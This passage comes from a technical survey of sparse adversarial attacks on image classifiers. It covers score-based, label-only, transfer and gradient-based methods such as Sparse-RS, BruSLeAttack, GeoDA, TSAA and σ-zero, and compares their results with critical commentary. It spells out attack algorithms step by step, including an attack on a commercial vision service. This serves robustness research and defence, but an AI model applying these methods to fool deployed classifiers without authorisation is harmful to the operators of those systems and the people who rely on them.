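Croce and colleagues also compared Sparse-RS with white-box attacks on ImageNet. The table gives robust error, which includes images misclassified before the attack, for budgets of 50 pixels and 50 colour values. It lists the strongest attack first within each budget. PGD0 takes gradient steps and keeps only the $k$ most useful pixel changes after each one. VFGA, FMN and PDPGD are also gradient-based.

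| Budget | Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | Sparse-RS | scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| | PGD0 | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| | CornerSearch | scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| | PGD0, estimated gradients | scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| 50 colour values | Sparse-RS | scores | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| | PDPGD | white-box | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| | FMN | white-box | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| | CornerSearch | scores | 76.0% | 62.0% |
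| | VFGA | white-box | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| | SparseFool | white-box | 43.6% | 42.0% |

The success rates imply that VGG misclassified about 24% of the images before any attack, so SparseFool's robust error of 43.6% means that it succeeded on only about a quarter of the images VGG had classified correctly. This is consistent with its earlier success on every image, because it had no pixel limit then and typically changed about 90 pixels on VGG-16.

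With a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS was clearly the strongest attack. When the budget counted individual colour values instead of pixels, its lead over PDPGD was much smaller, at 8 of 500 images on ResNet-50. CornerSearch did worse with up to 600,000 queries than Sparse-RS did with 10,000, although CornerSearch was run on only 100 images.

Sparse-RS also led on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the one trained against ℓ2 perturbations, Sparse-RS reached a robust error of 85.7% by changing 24 pixels, compared with 68.7% for PGD0. When the attacks changed 24 individual colour values instead, Sparse-RS reached 63.4%, compared with 52.9% for FMN, the best white-box attack.

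Sparse-RS had mixed results in targeted attacks. Croce and colleagues allowed 150 changes and 100,000 queries, and picked a random target class for each image. With a budget in pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images on VGG and 95.6% on ResNet-50, while PGD0 succeeded on 62.8% and 67.8%. With a budget in colour values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 90.8% and 80.0%, while PDPGD succeeded on 92.8% and 94.2%. The targeted version of Sparse-RS with 150 pixels needed an average of 9,895 queries on VGG, compared with 171 for the untargeted version.

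### Why less access gave better results

The white-box attacks did worse than Sparse-RS because of how they used the gradients. White-box access is not itself a handicap, since an attacker who has it can ignore the gradients and run Sparse-RS. A gradient shows the effect of a very small change to each colour value, while a sparse attack makes very large changes to a few. PGD0 also has to discard nearly all of each gradient step, because it may change only 50 of 50,176 pixels. Croce and colleagues argue that continuous optimisation is poorly suited to such a discrete constraint and more likely to get stuck. Random search avoids the problem because every image it tries already has the right number of changed pixels.

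The same experiments also show that gradients are useful. When Croce and colleagues replaced PGD0's exact gradients with estimates from score queries, its robust error on VGG dropped from 87.0% to 61.4%. PDPGD, a gradient-based attack, beat random search in the targeted test. Later white-box attacks that handle the sparsity constraint better have overtaken Sparse-RS.

A version of JSMA adapted to ImageNet seems to be an exception. It reached a robust error of 42.6% on VGG with exact gradients and 49.6% with estimated ones. However, the attack with exact gradients builds up a single set of pixels step by step. The attack with estimated gradients tries a new set of 50 pixels after every 10 queries as its estimate changes, so it gets up to 1,000 attempts.

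Score-based attacks are also useful when gradients are available but take too long to compute. This is the case for ABS and Binary ABS, two MNIST classifiers that run an optimisation for every prediction. Earlier tests with the Pointwise attack and a limit of 12 pixels had found robust errors of 31% and 23%. Croce and colleagues raised them to 55% and 51% with Sparse-RS on 100 images, so the classifiers were less robust than they had seemed.

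### Reducing the perturbation after success

*Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (2020), which introduced VFGA, criticizes Sparse-RS for changing $k$ pixels even when one would be enough. In one of the paper's ImageNet tests, Sparse-RS needed $k = 100$ to succeed on every image. At that setting, it could not find the one-pixel perturbations that VFGA found for some images.

Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), address this with a score-based attack called SA-MOO. It starts with at most $k$ changed pixels and keeps reducing the perturbation after the attack succeeds. Each colour value can change by 1, −1 or 0, and a pixel keeps its original colour if all three of its changes are 0. Reducing the perturbation's ℓ2 norm therefore also tends to reduce the number of changed pixels.

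SA-MOO maintains two candidate perturbations. In each round it makes new ones by exchanging some pixels between the two and then replacing others at random, as Sparse-RS does. It ranks the candidates by three rules:

- A candidate that fools the classifier beats one that does not.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller ℓ2 norm wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

Williams and Li allowed 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet, and SA-MOO used all of them. For comparison, they modified Sparse-RS to use SA-MOO's ranking rules and leave some colour values unchanged. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 150 pixels. The numbers of changed pixels are averages.

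| Network | SA-MOO success | Pixels | Modified Sparse-RS success | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 98.24% | 113 | 97.69% | 135 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.58% | 131 | 96.88% | 134 |
| Adversarially trained, first | 99.20% | 134 | 97.20% | 147 |
| Adversarially trained, second | 99.20% | 134 | 97.60% | 142 |

SA-MOO's main advantage is in the number of pixels, and it varies by network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted attack succeeded on 84.4% of images and changed 15 pixels on average. The modified Sparse-RS succeeded on 83.5% and changed 21. For targeted attacks, both succeeded on 44.2% and changed 18 and 21 pixels. (The caption in the paper assigns the higher rates to the targeted attacks, but this must be a mistake, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one.)

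Williams and Li did not test the original Sparse-RS, so these results do not show that SA-MOO succeeds more often than it does. In Croce and colleagues' experiments, the original fooled ResNet-50 on every correctly classified image by changing 150 pixels, although it was allowed up to 10,000 queries. It is also unclear how much SA-MOO gains from exchanging pixels between candidates, since removing this step did not affect its performance.

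Williams and Li also report much smaller ℓ2 norms for SA-MOO, but their figures cannot be ordinary ℓ2 norms. Changing 24 pixels by at most 1 in each of three channels gives a norm of at most $\sqrt{72}\approx 8.5$, but several of their averages with the 24-pixel limit are above 11. They may have reported squared norms.

### BruSLeAttack: learning from failed swaps

*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses the results of past swaps to guide later ones, which Sparse-RS does not do. Like Sparse-RS, it has a fixed pixel budget. It first generates one image of random corner colours, and each changed pixel takes the colour at its position in that image. The attack therefore chooses only the positions, whereas Sparse-RS also chooses among eight colours for each pixel.

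For every pixel, BruSLeAttack counts the rounds $n$ in which the pixel was in the chosen set and the number of times $a$ that removing it failed to lower the loss. It then computes

$$\frac{a+0.01}{n+0.01}.$$

A pixel that was in the set for 10 rounds gets a value of 0.30 if it had 3 failed removals and 0.001 if it had none. The attack is more likely to keep the pixel with the higher value, because failed removals suggest that it matters. This evidence is noisy, since the attack often removes several pixels at once and any of them could have caused the failure.

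BruSLeAttack converts the counts into probabilities through a Bayesian update with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to model uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It uses these probabilities to decide which pixels to keep. To choose new pixels, it multiplies each probability by the average colour difference between the original image and the random image at that position, which favours large changes. As in Sparse-RS, it accepts a new set only if the loss falls, and it replaces fewer pixels as the search goes on.

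Vo and colleagues compared the two attacks on 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, with 5,000 queries for each. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy remaining under Sparse-RS first and under BruSLeAttack second, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The networks are an ordinary ResNet-50, two adversarially trained ones, and one that adds random noise as a defence.

| Network | 20 pixels changed | 60 pixels changed | 100 pixels changed |
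|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6% / 24.0% | 7.6% / 2.6% | 4.6% / 1.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 43.8% / 42.2% | 19.0% / 18.4% | 12.2% / 11.8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 89.8% / 88.4% | 75.8% / 73.8% | 68.4% / 66.4% |
| Random noise | 90.8% / 85.0% | 73.6% / 61.0% | 56.8% / 42.6% |

BruSLeAttack was stronger in every case. Its lead was largest against random noise, but at most about 2 percentage points on the adversarially trained networks. Training against ℓ2 perturbations protected the network far better than training against ℓ∞ perturbations.

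In targeted attacks on ImageNet with about 200 changed pixels, BruSLeAttack was only slightly better than Sparse-RS. With about 500 pixels, its success rate on the ResNets was about 10 percentage points higher than that of Sparse-RS between 2,000 and 6,000 queries. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, was harder to fool. BruSLeAttack needed 10,000 queries to lower the transformer's accuracy as much as it lowered the ResNets' accuracy with 4,000. Vo and colleagues suggest that the transformer depends less on any small group of pixels because parts of it use information from the whole image, even in the early layers.

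The BruSLeAttack paper also reports attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only some labels. With about 250 changed pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack reached its target on all eight images shown, while Sparse-RS failed on four. The attack can therefore work on a real service, but eight images are too few to estimate a success rate.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes BruSLeAttack as the best score-based sparse attack. It proposes a defence that multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random factor at each query, and reports that this works better against BruSLeAttack than other randomised defences do. Suppose a swap lowers the true margin from 2.0 to 1.8. If the random factor is 0.9 before the swap and 1.1 after it, the attacker sees the margin rise from 1.80 to 1.98 and rejects a useful swap. A positive factor does not change the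 order of the scores, so the defence does not affect attacks that use only the predicted label.

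## Attacks that see only the label or a substitute model, 2018–2026

An attacker who sees only the label can't tell a useful swap of pixels from a useless one unless the image is near the decision boundary. Sparse label-only attacks therefore start from an image that already has a wrong label and work back towards the original, as the Boundary Attack does. An untargeted attack can start from heavy noise, and a targeted one from a real image of the target class. The attacker can count the changed pixels without a query, and needs queries only to check that a sparser candidate still fools the classifier.

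### Pointwise: restoring one pixel at a time

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, introduced the Pointwise attack because gradient-based attacks can fail on a classifier that merely masks its gradients. It works as follows:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the label changes.
2. Restore one changed pixel to its original value and query the classifier. Keep the restoration if the label is still wrong, and undo it otherwise.
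3. Do the same for every other changed pixel, and make further passes until a pass restores nothing.

When the attack ends, restoring any one of the pixels still altered would bring back the correct label, but a smaller set that changes the label may exist. Suppose the label changes once the altered pixels shift the score by 6, and the noise has altered three pixels that contribute 6, 3 and 3. If the attack tests the strongest pixel first, it restores that pixel, because the other two together still change the label. It then has to keep both, although the strongest pixel alone would have worked.

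The table gives the median number of pixels changed in MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each. ABS and Binary ABS are the classifiers that run an optimisation for every prediction.

| Classifier | Noise alone | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 44 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained against ℓ∞ | 13.5 | 4 |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36.5 |

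Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations made the MNIST network easier to fool with few pixels. By changing at most 12 pixels, the attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of training had roughly doubled the number of pixels SparseFool needed. Besides the dataset, the two cases differ in the size of the changes used in training, which reached 0.3 of the full brightness range on MNIST, about ten times the limit on CIFAR-10.

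Each pass takes one query per changed pixel. This is practical on MNIST, but 20,000 queries can restore at most 40% of the pixels in a 224×224 image.

### SparseEvo: evolving a mask

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, restore many pixels at once. Let $x$ be the original image and $z$ the misclassified starting image. A binary mask $m$ then defines a candidate

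$$x_i + m_i\,(z_i - x_i), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The candidate has the starting image's value where $m_i=1$ and the original image's value where $m_i=0$. Pointwise can also be described as a search over masks, one that turns ones into zeros one at a time. SparseEvo instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters earlier masks to make new ones and keeps the better ones. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes the binary mask as a way to reduce the search space.

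The mask limits each pixel to two values, the original and the one in the starting image. Even the best mask may therefore change more pixels than necessary, because changing one pixel to a third colour might have the same effect as changing several to their values in the starting image.

Vo and colleagues say SparseEvo was competitive with the white-box attacks of the time on ImageNet, even with a limited number of queries. They also tested it on vision transformers, which they say nobody had yet attacked using only the label.

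### RLGPA: choosing which groups to restore

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, starts from the observation that the best number of pixels to restore at once changes during the search. At first, most of the changed pixels are redundant, so the attack can restore a large group in one query. Later, a group of the same size nearly always includes a change that is still necessary for the attack to succeed.

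RLGPA counts colour values and makes its groups proportional to the number still changed. A group holds about 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of them. With the middle setting, this means 302 values when all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image differ, 10 values when 5,000 remain, and single values from 500 downwards. The attack has three ways to order its tests:

- It groups values by the size of their change and restores the smallest changes first.
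- It forms random groups and starts with those whose average change is largest.
- It starts with the groups whose values have the best record in earlier tests. A successfully restored value never changes again, so in practice these are the values with the fewest failed tests.

A small neural network picks one of seven combinations of group size and order. The attack then tests up to 32 groups, with one query each, before it forms new groups. The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to a numerical reward given mainly for restored values. Its inputs describe the progress of the search, such as the share of values still changed and the queries left, but not the image. It keeps what it has learned from one image to the next.

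Zhou and colleagues tested each type of attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded while keeping the share of changed values within a limit. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18.

| Attack | Queries | Limit | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 5% | 96% | 86% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 90% | 24% |
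| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 5% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 1% | 0% | 25% | 61% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 5,000 | 1% | 80% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | 1% | 0% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | 0.5% | not given | 29% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet vision transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 0.5% | not given | 15.5% | 73% |

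The 1% limit on CIFAR-10 allows changes to 30 colour values, and the 0.5% limit on ImageNet allows changes to 752. Pointwise does well in untargeted attacks but fails in targeted ones, which still changed a median of 66% of the values on ImageNet after 20,000 queries.

With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, SparseEvo was far ahead of RLGPA. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to learning, because RLGPA's network improves as it works through the images. The group sizes may be a simpler explanation. If all 3,072 values differ at the start, RLGPA needs about 600 successful tests to reduce that to 5%, even with the largest groups, so few of the 1,000 queries can fail. On ImageNet, where the budgets are much larger, RLGPA was already ahead at half the budget in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 45.5% against 20% at the 1% limit.

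RLGPA compares less well with white-box attacks than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, it changed a median of 0.34% of the values, close to the 0.37% for PGD0. But σ-zero, a newer gradient-based attack, changed only 0.09%. When attacks could change at most 0.1% of the values, σ-zero succeeded on 60.5% of images and RLGPA on 3.5%.

It is also doubtful how much of RLGPA's advantage comes from learning. Training the network on 40 images reduced the median number of changed values on 20 unseen test images from 165 to 23. However, in a separate targeted test, a fixed rule that always used the middle group size and the record of earlier tests did about as well as the learned choice, succeeding on 57% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 59%. Learning the group size brought no significant gain over keeping the middle setting. Regrouping mattered far more, because without it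 the median rose from 24.5 changed values to 128.

### GeoDA: estimating the normal from labels

Attacks that restore pixels use the label only to accept or reject a candidate. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include two of SparseFool's three, uses the label to estimate the normal to the boundary. This is possible because even a small step at the boundary can change the label, so the label carries information there.

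The attack first finds a boundary point $x_B$ by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. It then adds small random displacements $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_N$ to $x_B$ and queries each result. If the boundary is flat nearby, the label is wrong exactly when the displacement points towards the adversarial side. The estimated normal is

$$\hat w = \frac{\bar\mu}{\|\bar\mu\|_2}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \rho_i\,\eta_i,$$

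where $\rho_i$ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The signs turn all displacements towards the adversarial side. Their components along the normal then add up, while their components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel.

In a two-dimensional example, the true normal is $(1,0)$. The displacements $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$ give a wrong label, and $(-1,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ give the correct one. Flipping the signs of the last two and averaging all four gives $(1.5, 0.25)$, which points in the direction $(0.99, 0.16)$, so four queries are enough for a good estimate in this case.

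An image has many more dimensions, so the cancellation is much less complete. For independent Gaussian displacements and a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is roughly

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.64+d/N}}.$$

With 10,000 queries and the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 image, this is about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. Such a rough estimate can still help a dense attack, which moves along the whole vector. A sparse attack has to pick out the few largest entries, and noise can easily make the wrong ones look largest.

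GeoDA improves the boundary point over several rounds. In each round, the ℓ2 version moves from the original image along the latest estimated normal until it reaches the boundary, then estimates a new normal there. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the distance from the original image to the boundary point converges to the minimum if the boundary's curvature is small enough and the number of queries is unlimited.

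With a limited budget, the attack has to divide its queries among the rounds. An error in the normal shrinks by a factor $\lambda<1$ in every later round, so early errors matter less. Rahmati and colleagues show that the number of queries should grow geometrically:

$$\frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} \approx \lambda^{-2/3}.$$

They set $\lambda=0.6$ after trials on ten images, which gives each round about 1.4 times as many queries as the one before. The first round uses 70 queries, so a budget of 5,000 allows ten rounds, and the last one uses about 1,500.

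The sparse version takes its boundary point and normal from this ℓ2 attack and then solves the same linearised problem as SparseFool. It ranks the colour values by the size of their entries in $\hat w$, pushes the top $k$ to the end of their valid range, and finds the smallest $k$ that moves the image across the hyperplane. A binary search over $k$ takes 18 steps for a 224×224 image and needs no queries, because the attacker already has the hyperplane's equation. As in SparseFool, aiming somewhat beyond the boundary raises the fooling rate but changes more values.

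Rahmati and colleagues tested it on 350 correctly classified ImageNet images with a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Queries | Fooling rate | Median share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 0.23% |

With 10,000 queries, GeoDA changed about ten times as large a share of the image as SparseFool and still failed on 9% of images. One reason, besides its noisy estimate of the normal, is that GeoDA runs its sparse step only once, whereas SparseFool repeats its linearisation until the label changes. The exact factor is uncertain because the SparseFool figures are identical to those that Modas and colleagues published for ResNet-101, which count pixels, while GeoDA's count colour values.

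The restoration attacks find much sparser perturbations than GeoDA. In Zhou and colleagues' untargeted test on ResNet-50, Pointwise, SparseEvo and RLGPA changed medians of 0.24%, 0.26% and 0.04% of the values with 2,000 queries, compared with GeoDA's 3.04%. The two papers may have used different images and network weights, but those differences are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. GeoDA's flat model of the boundary helps it get close to the boundary with few queries, but checking actual restorations seems to remove unnecessary changes better.

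GeoDA can also use a substitute network. If the attacker has the normal $g$ from that network, the attack can draw more of its random displacements along $g$. Rahmati and colleagues found that, for dense ℓ2 attacks, a normal from a ResNet-34 clearly improved the estimate for ResNet-50.

### Why sparse perturbations transfer poorly

A transfer attack relies entirely on the substitute and sends the target only the finished image. SparseFool's perturbations rarely transferred, fooling other ImageNet networks on 8% to 28% of images. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes poor transfer to overfitting. Existing sparse attacks follow the substitute's gradients for a single image, so they pick pixels to which that particular network is sensitive.

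Minimum-norm attacks also stop as soon as they cross the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie a little farther away. In its usual form, GreedyFool, a white-box attack that adds pixels greedily, fooled the substitute, Inception v3, on every image by changing 0.11% of the pixels, but those images fooled the target, ResNet-50, only 2.2% of the time. When He and colleagues let the attack continue until the wrong class led by a wide margin, it changed 0.67% of the pixels and the transfer rate rose to 15.1%.

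### TSAA: training a generator

TSAA, an attack by He and colleagues, trains a separate neural network, the generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one. The generator learns from the whole ImageNet training set, with the substitute's scores as feedback. It outputs a vector $r$ of colour changes and a binary mask $m$ that selects pixels, and the perturbation is their product, $r \odot m$.

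This separation makes sparsity possible because training can penalise the ℓ1 norm of the mask, which removes pixels from the perturbation without weakening the changes at those that remain. When He and colleagues instead used a single output and penalised the perturbation, many changes became small but few became zero, and the generator still changed 83% of the pixels.

A binary mask is difficult to train because rounding to 0 or 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. TSAA therefore rounds each mask entry with probability one half during training and passes gradients only through the unrounded entries. A penalty also pushes all entries towards 0 or 1, so little changes when the trained generator rounds every entry.

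The table shows untargeted results on 5,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3 as the substitute. The middle columns give fooling rates. He et al. tuned the other attacks to change a similar share of pixels.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Inception v3 (substitute) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.56% | 56.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.7% | 62.19 |
| SparseFool | 0.52% | 100% | 11.8% | 24.5% | 7.0% | 8.80 |
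| GreedyFool | 0.67% | 100% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% | 63.12 |
| TSAA | 0.46% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% | 0.006 |

TSAA is weaker than SparseFool and GreedyFool on the substitute but usually several times stronger on other networks. One exception came with ResNet-50 as the substitute, when TSAA fooled Inception v3 on 25.9% of images and GreedyFool fooled it on 29.1% by changing slightly more pixels. He et al. suspect that the two networks' different image sizes caused this. Once trained, TSAA needs one pass through its generator per image, which takes six milliseconds, excluding training.

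They tested their overfitting explanation by training a new generator for each image on that image alone. This raised the success rate on the substitute model from 61.2% to 87.1% but lowered it on ResNet-50 from 63.8% to 44.0%, so training on more images improves transfer. The generator's design must also contribute, because the single-image generator still transferred twice as well as PGD0.

The comparison has no control with randomly placed pixels. On a 299×299 image, 0.46% is about 410 pixels, and in the SparseFool experiments about 90 random extreme pixels already fooled VGG-16 on 18% of images. Some of the 85.9% may reflect how easily VGG-16 fails when several hundred pixels have extreme colours.

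Targeted attacks rarely transferred. He et al. tested two target classes, using Inception v3 as the substitute. TSAA succeeded on at most 0.4% of images on any other network for "vulture", and on 3.7% to 10.4% for "bubble". GreedyFool almost always reached both targets on the substitute, but at most 0.16% of its images did so on other networks.

### Average and per-image pixel limits

TSAA has to change many more pixels when the changes must be faint. When each colour value could change by at most 10 of 255 levels, it changed 14.5% of the pixels to fool ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) used the same limit to compare older attacks with three generators, with an average of 10% to 13% of pixels changed. EGS-TSSA restricts TSAA's changes to regions that are important to the substitute model's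 prediction, and GPG trains its generator to imitate perturbations from a gradient-based attack.

The substitute was a ResNet-50, and the targets were five convolutional networks and five transformers. In the last column, an attack succeeds only if it also changes at most 10% of the image's pixels. For sPGD, a newer gradient-based attack, the table shows the version that transfers better.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All ten, at most 10% of pixels per image |
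|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| sPGD | 20.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| TSAA | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| EGS-TSSA | 29.2% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| GPG | 33.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| TSAA with density control | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| GPG with density control | 42.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |

The three original generators lead when the pixel limit applies to the average across images, but fall behind both gradient-based attacks when it applies to each image. An average limit lets a generator change more pixels in difficult images and fewer in easy ones. More than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG exceeded 10%, whereas PGD0 and sPGD enforce the limit on every image.

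After each pass through the training data, Song and Jung's density control raises the penalty on changed pixels if their average share is above the target and lowers it if the share is below. With this control, TSAA and GPG again performed best, but it did not help EGS-TSSA and it lowered the success rate on some target models, including Inception v3. Song and Jung tested only one substitute and one target density. Under the per-image limit, even the best combination failed in more than five out of six attacks.

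## Gradient-based attacks catch up, 2019–2026

In 2022 Sparse-RS, which uses only the network's output scores, beat white-box attacks that used its exact gradients. Newer white-box attacks outperform Sparse-RS on most networks. They still follow the gradient, but they are better at turning a dense gradient into changes to a few pixels.

### PGD0, Brendel–Bethge and FMN

PGD0, which comes from the same paper as CornerSearch, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for dense fixed-budget attacks. Each PGD step moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, then projects it back onto the set of allowed images. PGD0's projection keeps only $k$ changed pixels, so a pixel outside the current set has only one step to overtake a pixel whose change may have built up over many steps. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes PGD0 as very likely to get stuck in a local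 maximum of the loss.

The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB, 2019) is a minimum-norm attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards the original, much as the Boundary Attack does, but with gradients. It finds small perturbations, but each step takes a lot of computation. Plain BB often fails to find a starting point. The variant BBadv avoids this by always starting from another image that the network already assigns to a wrong class.

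FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack (2021), starts from the original image and takes gradient steps that need little computation, under a limit on the perturbation's norm. It tightens the limit when the perturbed image is adversarial and loosens it otherwise. BB and FMN both work for several norms, and Cinà and colleagues point out that FMN is not specially adapted to ℓ0.

### Sparse-PGD: separating positions from colours

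Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, has a fixed budget of $k$ pixels. Like the generator TSAA, it writes the perturbation as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel and the binary mask $m$ selects the $k$ pixels that actually change. The attack can't take gradient steps on a binary mask, so it gives each pixel a continuous score $\tilde m_i$ and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ highest scores. From a random start, it repeats these steps:

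1. Move every entry of $p$ that has a non-zero gradient by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Change the scores $\tilde m$ along their own gradient and select the top $k$ pixels again.
3. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, draw new random scores.

The two versions of the attack differ in the gradient they use in step 1. The exact gradient, or sparse gradient, is zero for every pixel outside the mask because the colour stored there has no effect on the image, so the attack improves only the colours of the $k$ selected pixels. The unprojected gradient replaces the mask's zeros and ones with $s(\tilde m_i)$, where the sigmoid function $s$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

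Suppose $k=1$ and three pixels have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. The mask selects only the first, but the sigmoid values are 0.65, 0.62 and 0.27. All three are positive and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the unprojected version changes all three stored colours by the same amount. These changes can affect which pixels are chosen, because the gradient of a pixel's score depends on its stored colour. A good position with a poor random colour may never enter the mask if the attack can't improve that colour first.

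Zhong and Liu call the sparse gradient better at exploitation and the unprojected one better at exploration. They tested the components of the sparse-gradient version on a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ℓ1 perturbations, allowing at most 20 changed pixels. PGD0 without restarts left an accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into colours and a mask weakened the attack on its own, leaving 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered the accuracy to 33.9%, and redrawing them when the mask got stuck lowered it to 18.1%. The split therefore helps only when combined with a good way of updating the mask.

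### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed values

σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, has no fixed budget. It looks for the fewest changed colour values by adding an approximate count of them to the loss. For an image with $d$ colour values, it minimises

$$L(x+\delta) + \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

$L$ is the margin plus 1 if the network classifies the image correctly, and 0 otherwise. The average count is always below 1, so any adversarial image has a lower objective than any correctly classified image.

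Each term of the sum is close to 0 for a very small change and close to 1 for a large one. A change of 0.01 contributes $0.0001/0.0011 = 0.09$, and a change of 0.5 contributes $0.25/0.251 = 0.996$. The true count for these two changes is 2, and the smooth count is 1.09.

This count favours sparse perturbations because its gradient pushes small changes towards zero much harder than large ones. The derivative of each term, $2\delta_i\sigma/(\delta_i^2+\sigma)^2$, is 16.5 at 0.01 and 0.016 at 0.5, so the push is about a thousand times stronger on the smaller change. The ℓ1 norm would push both equally.

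However, the slope also disappears at zero itself, so gradient descent tends to leave many values slightly changed. σ-zero removes them with a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 0.3. Beginning with $\delta=0$ and a step size $\eta$ of 1, each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move $\delta$ against this gradient by $\eta$ times its value, and clip the image to the valid range.
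3. Reset every change smaller than $\tau$ to zero.
4. Reduce $\eta$ slightly, following a fixed schedule.
5. If the image is adversarial, raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ and save the perturbation if it is the sparsest so far. Otherwise, lower $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$.

In the first step, the smooth count has zero gradient and the largest entry of the scaled gradient is 1. The attack therefore changes only the colour values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest, except any that the valid range blocks. If these changes fool the network, the loss $L$ becomes flat and the count alone determines the next step, which shrinks the perturbation. If the label becomes correct again, the loss moves the image back across the boundary. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, this attack needs no separate search for the weight of the loss.

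For a change well above $\sqrt\sigma \approx 0.03$, the slope of the count is roughly $2\sigma/\delta_i^3$. When the count alone determines the step, dividing the gradient by its largest entry cancels $\sigma$. A change of 0.3 then moves towards zero about eight times as far as a change of 0.6, so the attack tends to remove the smallest surviving changes first. The cancellation probably explains why $\sigma$ hardly matters. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the median number of changed values stayed between 5 and 7 for every $\sigma$ from $10^{-7}$ to 0.1.

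Cinà and colleagues also removed parts of the attack in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. The median rose to 3,070 without the threshold and to 65 without scaling the gradient. Fixing the threshold at its starting value left the median at 32 and lowered the share of images fooled by changing at most 50 values only from 73.0% to 71.7%, so adapting the threshold contributes little once the gradient is scaled. They conclude that every component is essential, including the smooth count. But every version in this test used the smooth count, so the results cannot show how much it contributes.

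### How σ-zero compares with other minimum-norm attacks

Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero for 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries if each backward pass counts as a query. Their "attack success rate" is a robust error, because it includes images that the network misclassified before the attack. The medians also include these images, counted as having zero changed values. Every attack has a median of 0 on two of the six ImageNet networks, so these networks misclassified at least half of the test images before any attack.

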